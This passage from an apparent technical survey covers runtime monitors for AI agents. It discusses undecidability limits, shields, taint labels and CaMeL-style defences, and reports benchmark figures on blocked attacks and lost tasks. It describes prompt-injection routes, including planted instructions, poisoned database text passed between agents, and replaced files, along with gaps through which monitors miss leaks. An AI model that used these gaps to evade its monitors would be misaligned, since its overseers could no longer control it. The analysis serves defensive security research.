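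$$\text{the script leaks} \iff M \text{ finishes}$$

If a checker could determine from the text of any script whether it leaks, it could also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Amer and colleagues restate the theorem for the actions programs perform rather than the results they return, because a program can do harm without ever returning a result.

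Stopping the leak is much easier, because the mail server can block the email when it arrives, without determining in advance whether $M$ will finish. If $M$ runs forever, no email arrives. For any fixed set of harmful actions, a monitor is complete if it receives every action, can stop each one, and stops a program exactly when its next action is in the set.

Running a harmful script eventually reveals the harmful action, but no procedure can confirm every safe script as safe, since a script that has done nothing wrong so far may still be running $M$. A complete check is possible if scripts are restricted to those whose number of steps a checker can calculate from their text, such as a script that goes through a table once, row by row. The checker can then run the script in isolation for that many steps and see whether it takes a harmful action.

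Filters on a language model's output are programs. Amer and colleagues prove that when a policy forbids infinitely many outputs and the model could produce any text, no single algorithm can determine from a filter's code whether the filter is sound and be right for every filter.

Waiting for the harmful act no longer helps when that act is sending text. Suppose the assistant must never email anybody a script that would delete the recipient's files. Writing a file, attaching it and sending it are all ordinary actions, so when the assistant sends the email, the monitor has to determine what the script would do if somebody ran it. This is the prediction problem again, and Amer and colleagues prove that no complete monitor exists for such a policy. But if a second monitor on the recipient's computer can stop deletions, nobody has to predict what the script would do.

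Some judgments about text are decidable. For example, an algorithm can search an email for exact copies of the 40 customer rows. Detecting a paraphrase of them is hard because nobody has defined precisely what counts as one. The theorems don't settle whether an algorithm could recognise every message that would persuade a person to do harm, because the proof covers only an idealised recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory.

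### What a gate with limited memory can enforce

An algorithm may exist but need a kind of memory the monitor doesn't have. Ray works out what is possible for a gate, a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. Ray's gate has a fixed number of internal states, a few slots for values such as a user's name, and counters, which can include one for each recipient. It can also use the answers to fixed questions, such as whether a text contains personal data. Ray's theorem assumes these answers are always right.

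Such a gate can be a complete check for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and a machine of the same kind can recognise the sequences that are still permitted. A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets this test. The gate keeps a daily total for each recipient and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap, though it needs a trusted clock to supply the date. The ban on sending after permission is withdrawn needs only a flag. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on identifying personal data, which in practice is done by a judge that makes mistakes.

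No complete gate exists for the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", however much memory the gate has, because the rule isn't a safety property. A transparent gate has to allow the payment, since a confirmation may follow, and it can't reverse the payment if none comes.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's *Edit Automata* (2003) studied more powerful monitors, which can hold actions back and insert others. Ray points out that such a monitor could hold each payment until the agent proposes the confirmation. That would work if the confirmation is an internal form, but not if it is a supplier's receipt, because the supplier won't confirm money that hasn't arrived.

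Before using a set of rules, an administrator might also want to know whether the rules can ever block anything, since a rule that can never fire is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so somebody could write a rule that fires only if the imitated program finishes. The gate can still enforce this rule, because it only has to update the counters after each action and check whether it has reached the forbidden state.

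An algorithm can answer the administrator's question for simpler rules. The counters must only go up, each test must compare one counter with a fixed number, and what happens with one recipient must not affect another. For example, if the cap is 500 euros per recipient, counted in whole euros, all totals above 500 are equivalent. The algorithm can treat them all as 501, which leaves only 502 values to check. Since recipients are independent, checking one is enough to reach a conclusion about all of them. Spending caps, quotas and rules such as "log in before access" all meet these conditions. Comparing two rising counters, such as refunds granted and goods returned, can make the question undecidable again, because the difference between them can rise and fall.

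### Enforcement without trust in the model

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, make the strongest case that a contract can be enforced without trusting the model. Their agents attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, so a ban on all attacks would stop them from doing their job. In their example contract, the agent may fetch pages from any subdomain of example.com, make at most 10,000 requests, and send reports only to the operator's dashboard. It may not submit data, access local files or start programs.

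The monitor admits an event only if five conditions hold: the target is in scope, the contract allows this type of event, no prohibition applies to it, the running totals stay within budget, and any disclosure declared in the event goes to a permitted destination. If a page in the permitted domain redirects the agent to another domain, the monitor admits the request for the page but not the request that follows the redirect. The same scope check blocks the request if an agent follows a planted instruction to send its findings to an attacker's site.

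Let $P$ be any finite sequence of events that the agent proposes, and let $\mathrm{Run}_C(P)$ be the events that the monitor for contract $C$ lets through. The main theorem is

$$\mathrm{Run}_C(P) \models C \quad \text{for every } P$$

which means that whatever gets through satisfies the contract. The proof builds up the record one event at a time. An empty record satisfies the contract. If the monitor denies the next event, the record stays as it was. If the monitor admits the event, the event has passed the five checks, so the longer record satisfies the contract as well. The agent's reasons for proposing the event play no part in the proof, which therefore covers a hijacked or deliberately hostile model. David and colleagues verified the core theorems with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

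The company then has to trust the software around the model instead. David and colleagues assume that the monitor works correctly and that nobody can tamper with it. They also list three things that each installation has to establish for itself:

- Every real effect of the relevant kinds appears as a correct event.
- Every such event reaches the monitor before it happens, and cannot happen after a denial.
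- The event's labels include every disclosure that the contract should control.

Lean cannot verify these, because they are facts about a particular installation, and they can be hard to establish. A recorder in the operating system can detect an encrypted web connection but not whether the agent is fetching or submitting data, so a rule about that has to run before encryption. A name in the permitted domain may lead to a server that belongs to another company. David and colleagues developed the formal model but did not build the enforcement system.

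In the office, the theorem would cover the altered month-end script if the monitor controlled every network connection made by any program the assistant starts. The script's connection to an outside address would then be an event outside the contract's scope, and the monitor would deny it. Emails are harder to cover because the events record destinations, types and sizes but not content, so something has to label each email as containing customer records or not. If a language model does the labelling, the guarantee depends on those labels being correct, so the company still has to trust a model.

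### Removing one condition at a time

Ligatti and colleagues already listed several ways a monitor can fail. It may not observe an action, or may be unable to change it. The policy may depend on a hidden fact or on several runs at once. The program may corrupt the monitor. In the office, dropping each condition for a complete check has the following result.

| What goes wrong | Office example | Result |
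|---|---|---|
| The monitor doesn't receive a relevant event | The altered script sends out the customer list | Harmful and harmless histories leave the same log |
| The monitor can't stop the harmful event | The mail server sends the scheduled folder at 8:00 | The monitor can detect the leak but not prevent it |
| No definite step breaks the rule | Someone must eventually confirm every payment | The monitor never reaches a step at which it should block |
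| The rule compares several possible histories | Replies to outsiders must reveal nothing about customers | A full record of one history doesn't settle the matter |
| No algorithm recognises every violation | The assistant must not send a script that would delete files | Every monitor makes infinitely many errors |

### Rules about what could have happened

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish rules about single runs from rules about a whole system. A ban on writing to the network after reading a file is a rule about single runs, because the record of one run is enough to check it. A hyperproperty is a rule about the set of all runs a system could produce, such as a requirement that the average response time across all runs be at most one second. Whether one slow run is acceptable under that rule depends on how fast the others are.

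Suppose a consultant asks the office assistant for a meeting. The assistant read the customer list that morning, and it offers either Thursday or Friday. If it picks the day at random, its answer reveals nothing about the customers. If it offers Thursday when the largest customer has cancelled and Friday otherwise, a consultant who knows the pattern learns about the cancellation. In both cases, the record may show that the assistant read the list and then sent the same email offering Thursday.

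With the altered script, a better record would have exposed the leak. Here, a complete record of every event in the run is not enough, because the rule also concerns the day that the assistant would have offered if the customer had stayed. Noninterference, a standard form of this rule, requires that secret inputs make no difference to what outsiders observe. Leaving aside a technical condition, Clarkson and Schneider write it as

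$$\forall t \in T\ \exists t' \in T:\ \text{secret}(t') = \varnothing \ \text{ and } \ \text{public}(t') = \text{public}(t)$$

where $T$ is the set of possible runs. Every run $t$ must have a counterpart $t'$ with no secret inputs and the same public events. A monitor has the record of $t$, but $T$ consists almost entirely of runs that never happened.

Blocking can even create a violation of such a rule. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer restricts it to the runs in which it outputs the secret bit, every output reveals the secret. Similarly, if the assistant chose days at random and a monitor blocked offers of Friday only after a cancellation, the monitor would create a leak.

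A tester can give the assistant the same request with two different customer lists and compare the results, which a live monitor can't do. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces rule languages for comparing runs, because the standard languages can refer to only one run at a time. If the assistant's answers vary even with the same list, the tester would need many runs with each list to compare how often it offers each day. The result would cover only the requests that somebody thought to test.

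### Whether permitted steps can leak a right

Operating systems already faced the problem of composed harm in the 1970s. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether a series of permitted steps could ever give a user a right the user should not have. They described a computer's state as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and a set of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, such as one that lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it.

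Tripunitara and Li give a small example in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file that nobody has the right to read. Users can create files, which they then own, and they can hand over ownership. An owner who can read a file can let others read it. Ownership can spread to new cells of the table, since Alice can create another file, but the right to read can't spread because only somebody who already has it can grant it.

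Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) outlines the proof, in which the table of rights simulates a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer. Each command carries out one step of the machine, so whether a certain right ever appears in a new cell depends on whether the machine finishes.

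Harrison and colleagues noted that their result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. They gave one for systems in which each command makes only a single change to the table, but they called these systems "not terribly realistic". A command in such a system can't both create a file and make somebody its owner. Tripunitara and Li corrected two of the paper's arguments, leaving its main result intact. The analysis of single-change systems had wrongly ignored commands that delete things, and they repaired the proof. They also corrected an argument about leaks of a right to one particular file, and proved that this version of the question is undecidable too.

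Suppose the company's agents can create shared folders, hand over ownership and grant one another access. If the access rules are general enough, no standard procedure can determine whether the mail agent could ever gain the right to read the customer folder. A monitor that has to approve every change of rights doesn't need that answer, because it can block the change that would give the mail agent that right. This protects the folder but not the records, since the records agent could copy the rows into a folder the mail agent can already read.

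### Finite systems, error rates and blocking everything

A problem can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many programs or texts, and real systems are finite. Amer and colleagues accept this for language models with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many forbidden outputs, so a complete list of them would be a complete check. But an alphabet of 30 characters allows about $10^{1477}$ texts of 1,000 characters, and someone would have to classify them all to make the list. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm can produce the right check for every length limit. A check that takes little compute may still exist for a particular system, so undecidability alone is weak evidence about whether a given product can work.

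A finite system's log can still lack the information needed to detect harm. The altered script and the unaltered one leave the same log entry no matter how small the office is, even if each script is only a few lines long.

A theorem about infinitely many errors also doesn't determine how often errors occur, so it is not evidence that guardrails usually fail. Amer and colleagues show that for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, a sound check can block as small a share of permitted outputs as one likes. The check passes a finite list of common permitted outputs and blocks everything else. Someone has to determine which common outputs are permitted, however, and no single algorithm can do this for every list if the policy is undecidable.

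Attackers, however, choose unusual outputs on purpose. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of all uses comes from attackers, that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the check with probability $\sigma$, and that each success does at least $\lambda$ of damage. The average loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

If attackers account for one use in 1,000, succeed half the time and cause a million euros of damage with each success, the average loss is at least 500 euros per use, even if the error rate in ordinary use is low.

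These theorems rule out preventing all the harm while allowing all the permitted work. The company can still prevent the harm if it is willing to give up permitted work, because blocking everything is sound even when the policy is undecidable.

A monitor can meet a formal guarantee on missed violations while blocking much of the harmless work. Ray tested a method that uses known violations to set a blocking threshold, so that the expected share of missed violations stays below a target. With a target of 5%, the method set thresholds at which all 23 judge models blocked everything, because half of a test set with only 35 violations was too small to support any other threshold. With a target of 10%, one judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

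### Which obstacles are mathematical

An obstacle is mathematical in the strong sense if it would remain even after the company had recorded and controlled everything it could. No method can predict what every possible program will do, or determine for every set of access rules whether a right can leak. A monitor with the record of only one run can't enforce every rule about all possible runs, and a monitor that can only allow or block actions can't guarantee that something will eventually happen. The company can often get around these obstacles by changing what it asks for, for example by stopping the act instead of predicting it, or by requiring the confirmation before the payment.

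Most of the office leaks were engineering problems. The altered script, the nightly backup and the scheduled mailing all got past the monitor because it was in the wrong place. No theorem rules out monitoring every route out of the company, though doing so could be slow and expensive, and staff might overlook a route. The argument from identical logs is a mathematical proof, but it applies only while the company keeps the same log.

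A complete check could exist for the ban on customer records leaving the company if every route out passed through a monitor and an algorithm could recognise a customer record. The company could make records recognisable by defining a record as an exact copy of a row, but the check would then miss paraphrases.

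## Blocking whenever harm cannot be ruled out

Anyone in the company can save files in the shared brochures folder. A colleague asks the assistant to email the whole folder to an outside partner. Somebody may have saved a copy of the renewals list there earlier, but the assistant's log would be the same either way. No complete check exists for this log, but the company can still have a sound one if it gives up transparency. The monitor then allows the email only if it would be harmless in every situation that fits the log. Because the renewals list could be in the folder, the monitor blocks the email, even though the folder holds only brochures on most days.

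To avoid blocking everything, the monitor has to keep track of what could be true at each moment.

### Tracking every possible state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe how to do this for agents that learn by trial and error and observe only part of their surroundings. Their monitor, called a shield, keeps a set of all the world states that fit the actions and observations so far. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, continue this work and write the update as

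$$B' = \{\, s' : P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0 \,\}$$

Here $B$ is the current set, $a$ is the action and $z$ is what the monitor observes afterwards. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(z \mid s')$ is the probability of observing $z$ in $s'$. The rule uses only whether these probabilities are zero, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often colleagues misplace files.

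| Time | Event | Possible contents of the folder | Email to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The monitor searches the folder and finds only brochures | Brochures only | Allowed |
| 12:00 | Colleagues have had three hours to save files | Brochures only, or brochures and the renewals list | Blocked |
| 12:01, one outcome | The monitor locks and searches the folder and finds only brochures | Brochures only | Allowed |
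| 12:01, other outcome | The monitor locks and searches the folder and finds the list | Brochures and the renewals list | Blocked |

At noon, the monitor can't determine whether the list is in the folder, so it blocks the email either way. If it searches the folder and finds only brochures, it can rule out the list being there. It must then keep the folder locked until the email has been sent, because otherwise the list could be added after the search. The search must also be able to detect paraphrased records. If it recognises only exact copies, the monitor can't rule out that the folder holds a paraphrase, so it keeps blocking the email.

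A shield also checks what an action could lead to, since an action that is harmless now can lead to a state in which nobody can prevent the harm. Carr and colleagues call a set of states winning if some way of acting from it is certain to avoid the bad states. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is winning. In the office, neither the assistant nor its monitor can stop the nightly backup once the session has ended. A shield whose model included the backup would therefore block the assistant from saving the 40 customer rows to the reports folder.

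In their simulated tests, the agents explored safely only with a shield. Agents that received the set of possible states as extra information, but could still choose any action, sometimes made unsafe choices. Shielded agents also often learned faster, because they wasted less time on dangerous actions. None of the agents was a language model, and the researchers worked from a model of each environment.

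The number of sets grows very quickly. If each of 20 folders may or may not hold the list, there are $2^{20}$ states, about a million, and $2^{1{,}048{,}576} - 1$ non-empty sets of them. The 2025 method of Carr and colleagues splits an environment into parts and computes a separate shield for each. In one example, it divides a grid of squares into quarters. Each shield's model includes the squares just across the border of its quarter, so that the shield can check moves out of it. The method produced shields for environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

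An office monitor could likewise keep a separate set for each folder, with at most two states in each, but it would lose some precision. If the company knows that only one copy of the list exists and that it is in one of two folders, finding it in one shows that the other doesn't contain it. A monitor that tracks the folders separately would block the second folder too until somebody searched it.

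### Labels that only accumulate

A method that needs less computation replaces the set of possible contents with a label such as "may contain customer records". When the assistant reads the renewals list, the label passes to its context, and from there to everything it writes afterwards. The monitor can't determine what the assistant did with the list, so it has to treat any later output as possibly drawing on it. An output with several sources gets the strictest of their labels, so nothing the assistant does can lower a label. Even the lunch order to the caterer is labeled as possibly containing customer records.

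Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, use labels both before and during a session. Their system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, requires each tool to have a written policy stating the highest sensitivity level of the data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether it can send data out. Before a session starts, the system combines the policies of all the agent's tools, takes the strictest value for each property, and refuses combinations that conflict.

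During the session, the system updates the level each time the agent reads something:

$$C \leftarrow \max(C, C_r)$$

where $C$ is the session's level and $C_r$ is the level of the item just read. In one of three worked scenarios, an agent reads public documents and product prices, then queries salary data that must not leave the company. When it next tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session. It would do the same if the file contained only the product prices.

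The researchers tested the pre-session check on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. By default, every tool must be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session, and the system rejected 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a looser mode, a tool may handle data above its own level as long as no sensitive data can leave the company. The system still rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples in this mode. In both modes, the policy for sending email was incompatible with each of the other 15, so an office assistant that reads files and sends email could not start a session.

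These figures count combinations of policies, and they depend on how the researchers assigned the levels. They don't show how many real tasks a company would lose, because no agent attempted any tasks in the study. Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can correct a policy that blocks too much but can't take back a leak. That is a good reason to start strict if someone has time to make the corrections.

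A provenance graph is more precise than one label for a whole session, which treats everything the agent writes as equally suspect. The graph records which call produced each piece of data and which later calls used it. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) gives each piece of data one of five trust levels, and a call gets the lowest level of anything it depends on, directly or through earlier calls. The graph can also assign different levels to parts of one record, such as a high level to a contact's name and a low level to the email address that an outsider supplied.

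Chinaei's graph also includes refused actions, since a refusal can disclose information. If the monitor won't let the assistant open a file in a folder of cancelled contracts, the assistant may learn that the file exists and therefore that a certain customer has left. It could mention this in an email without having read any protected data. The monitor therefore links each refusal to the agent's next call and blocks that call.

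Chinaei tested the graph on three hand-built scenarios: a refusal followed by a disclosure, untrusted text passed through an intermediate tool, and a record with both trusted and untrusted parts. The graph led to a block in all three, while a simpler monitor that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier missed all three. The checks took less than a millisecond. Each scenario was designed to need a particular feature of the graph, so these results were to be expected. Chinaei did not measure false alarms and acknowledges that the rule about refusals will cause some. For example, the rule would block a lunch order that happened to follow a refused request. It can also miss an influence that appears only several calls later.

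### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds strict separation into the agent itself. It divides the work between two language models:

1. One model reads the user's request and writes a program that sets out the steps. It never reads emails, web pages or other untrusted data.
2. A second model reads the untrusted data when the program needs something extracted or summarised. It can't call any tools.
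3. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call.

Text planted in an email can affect a summary, but it can't add a step to the program. The interpreter also labels data by its source, so when the second model summarises the renewals list, the summary gets the same label as the list. The check therefore covers paraphrases that a search for copied rows would miss.

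*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with "comparable task performance". Later tests also found strong security, but not comparable performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *AgentSys* (2026) also measured no successful attacks and about 30% of tasks completed. Both papers were promoting competing systems, but *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found much the same across 15 open models, most of them small. CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 16.7% to 0.14%, and the share of tasks completed from 59.4% to 24.9%.

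Only part of this loss comes from blocking. CaMeL also loses a task whenever the model fails to write a working program. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without one, and on the worst model 68% did. This failure rate showed no significant trend with model capability. Even a model that writes working programs has to plan before reading any data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with no rules about where data could go. Across five models and 112 industrial maintenance tasks, its completion rate was still an average of 21.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary agents. For the two strongest models, the gap was 13.4 points. Most failures happened because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the program was already fixed.

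*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) isolated the effect of CaMeL's rules by running it with the rules off and then on. With GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs (66.7%) without the rules and 18 (37.5%) with them. With a second model, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. The rules cut completed runs by close to half, though the margins of error are wide because the runs were 16 tasks repeated three times. This is the most direct measurement in this report of how much work is lost by blocking whenever harm can't be ruled out.

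Such controlled comparisons are rare. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which tested defences for agents' memory, notes that security evaluations seldom report how much a defence impairs ordinary traffic. It also found that most of the impairment previously reported for one defence came from a change of model, not from the defence.

A strict rule can also block fewer ordinary tasks than a low completion rate suggests. Xu and colleagues' system, CapLite, changes something in the world only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target exactly. None of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded. CapLite completed just 28.1% of ordinary tasks, but a value missing from the request caused only 8% to 12% of the failures. In 43% of the failures, the model had left a necessary action out of its plan.

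Another way to reduce the loss is to keep sensitive data out of the agent's context until it is needed. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use a web browser. The agent receives a placeholder instead of a private message or a stranger's review, and it can pass the placeholder on without reading the text. The agent's label becomes stricter only if it opens the placeholder. In the office, the assistant could attach the renewals list to an internal email without reading it and still write to the caterer afterwards.

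SPIDES asks the user before any action that would break a rule, so the user can allow legitimate exceptions. Across five frontier models, it completed 67.1% to 86.1% of 56 harmless tasks. No attack succeeded, even though the test let the attacker dictate the response of any model that had read untrusted text. The test websites were already labeled correctly, but on the real web each site's operator would have to supply the labels.

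Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets its program declare in advance that it may use certain untrusted data, such as the bank details on a bill that the user has asked it to pay. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its rules on. When these declarations were forbidden, Randori completed five fewer runs with one other model and six fewer with another. Allowing them let 2 of 1,296 attacks through. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

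### Where the guarantee breaks

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield is sound only if its model includes every change that can happen, though the model may also include changes that never happen. If the monitor's model omits the nightly backup, saved files stay in the company in every state in its set, so the monitor lets the assistant save the report.

The monitor can sometimes detect the mistake. If no state in the set could have produced what the monitor observes, the update returns an empty set, and the monitor can stop the agent and alert somebody. It can't detect the missing backup this way, because the assistant's log looks the same with or without the backup. Adding every imaginable change to the model would protect against omissions, but the set would soon contain a harmful state for almost any action. Carr and colleagues note that a shield that only has to avoid bad states may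 end up blocking every action.

Labels fail when data leaves the system that tracks them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL. When one agent put text from a database into its instructions to another, the second agent treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. An instruction planted in the database could then change the second agent's program. The researchers prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can include results in their instructions to each other.

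In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never when the agents sent instructions and data through separate channels. The separate channels reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by another 3.2 points on average. The 0.2% rate suggests that the gap seldom mattered for the benchmark's attacks, which were not designed to exploit it.

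Labels can also go missing inside the tracked system. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels a value when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged. Suppose a program starts with the note "renewing" and replaces it with "cancelled" if the customer list shows a cancellation. If the list shows none, the note stays "renewing" and gets no label, yet anyone who reads it can infer that the customer hasn't cancelled.

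Fixing these gaps means labelling more data, which makes the build-up of caution worse. A new session can start with a clean context, but the files have to keep their labels, or the note about the three largest customers would get out on Tuesday as before. Each report that draws on a labelled file also gets the label, as does each summary of that report. After a year, most of the company's documents may carry the label, including many that no longer contain any customer data.

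A person or program then has to remove labels that no longer apply. Chinaei points out that this must happen outside the model's control, since an agent that could remove its own labels would defeat their purpose. A program can safely remove a document's label if it can check the relevant fact, for instance that the document contains only a total for all customers and the company allows such totals to leave the company. Other cases need a person's judgement, but a person who clears fifty documents a day will probably stop reading them.

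### Taking the access away

The company could instead remove the access that makes a leak possible. If the month-end script runs under an account that can't open the customer folder, even an altered version can't read the list there, so the monitor doesn't have to identify which version ran. Removing the backup program's right to read the reports folder would likewise keep the quarterly review inside the company, whether or not it contains customer rows.

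Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the fact that planted text can't add a tool call to the program written for the user's task. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a call that the program would never contain. These attacks should fail even with the data-flow rules off. In practice, there were exceptions in two runs, where the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly and the agent wrote a program that could call any tool the file named.

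A system can remove access for a whole session, as the Compositor does when it refuses a combination of tools, or for a single call, as the sandboxes of Adam and colleagues do. Longer restrictions block a larger amount of harmless work. In session B of the original office example, the assistant sent the outside email before it read the renewals list, so a monitor with labels allows the session. A company that never gives one session both the customer folder and outside email would need two assistants for the same work, and a cache shared between them could still let customer data reach outside email.

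Removing access by hand also requires knowing about each route, and nobody in the office had thought of the backup. It is safer to start every program with no access and grant only what somebody asks for. An overlooked backup program would then fail to copy the reports folder. That would be a nuisance, possibly a serious one, but an administrator could find the failure in an error report, while the leak left no such trace.

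Some jobs require dangerous access. An assistant that reports a team's total pay has to read the salaries, and one that answers customers has to send email outside the company. A company can limit how often such an assistant acts, as LoopHarness does with irreversible actions, but a single answer about a five-person team may reveal a salary.
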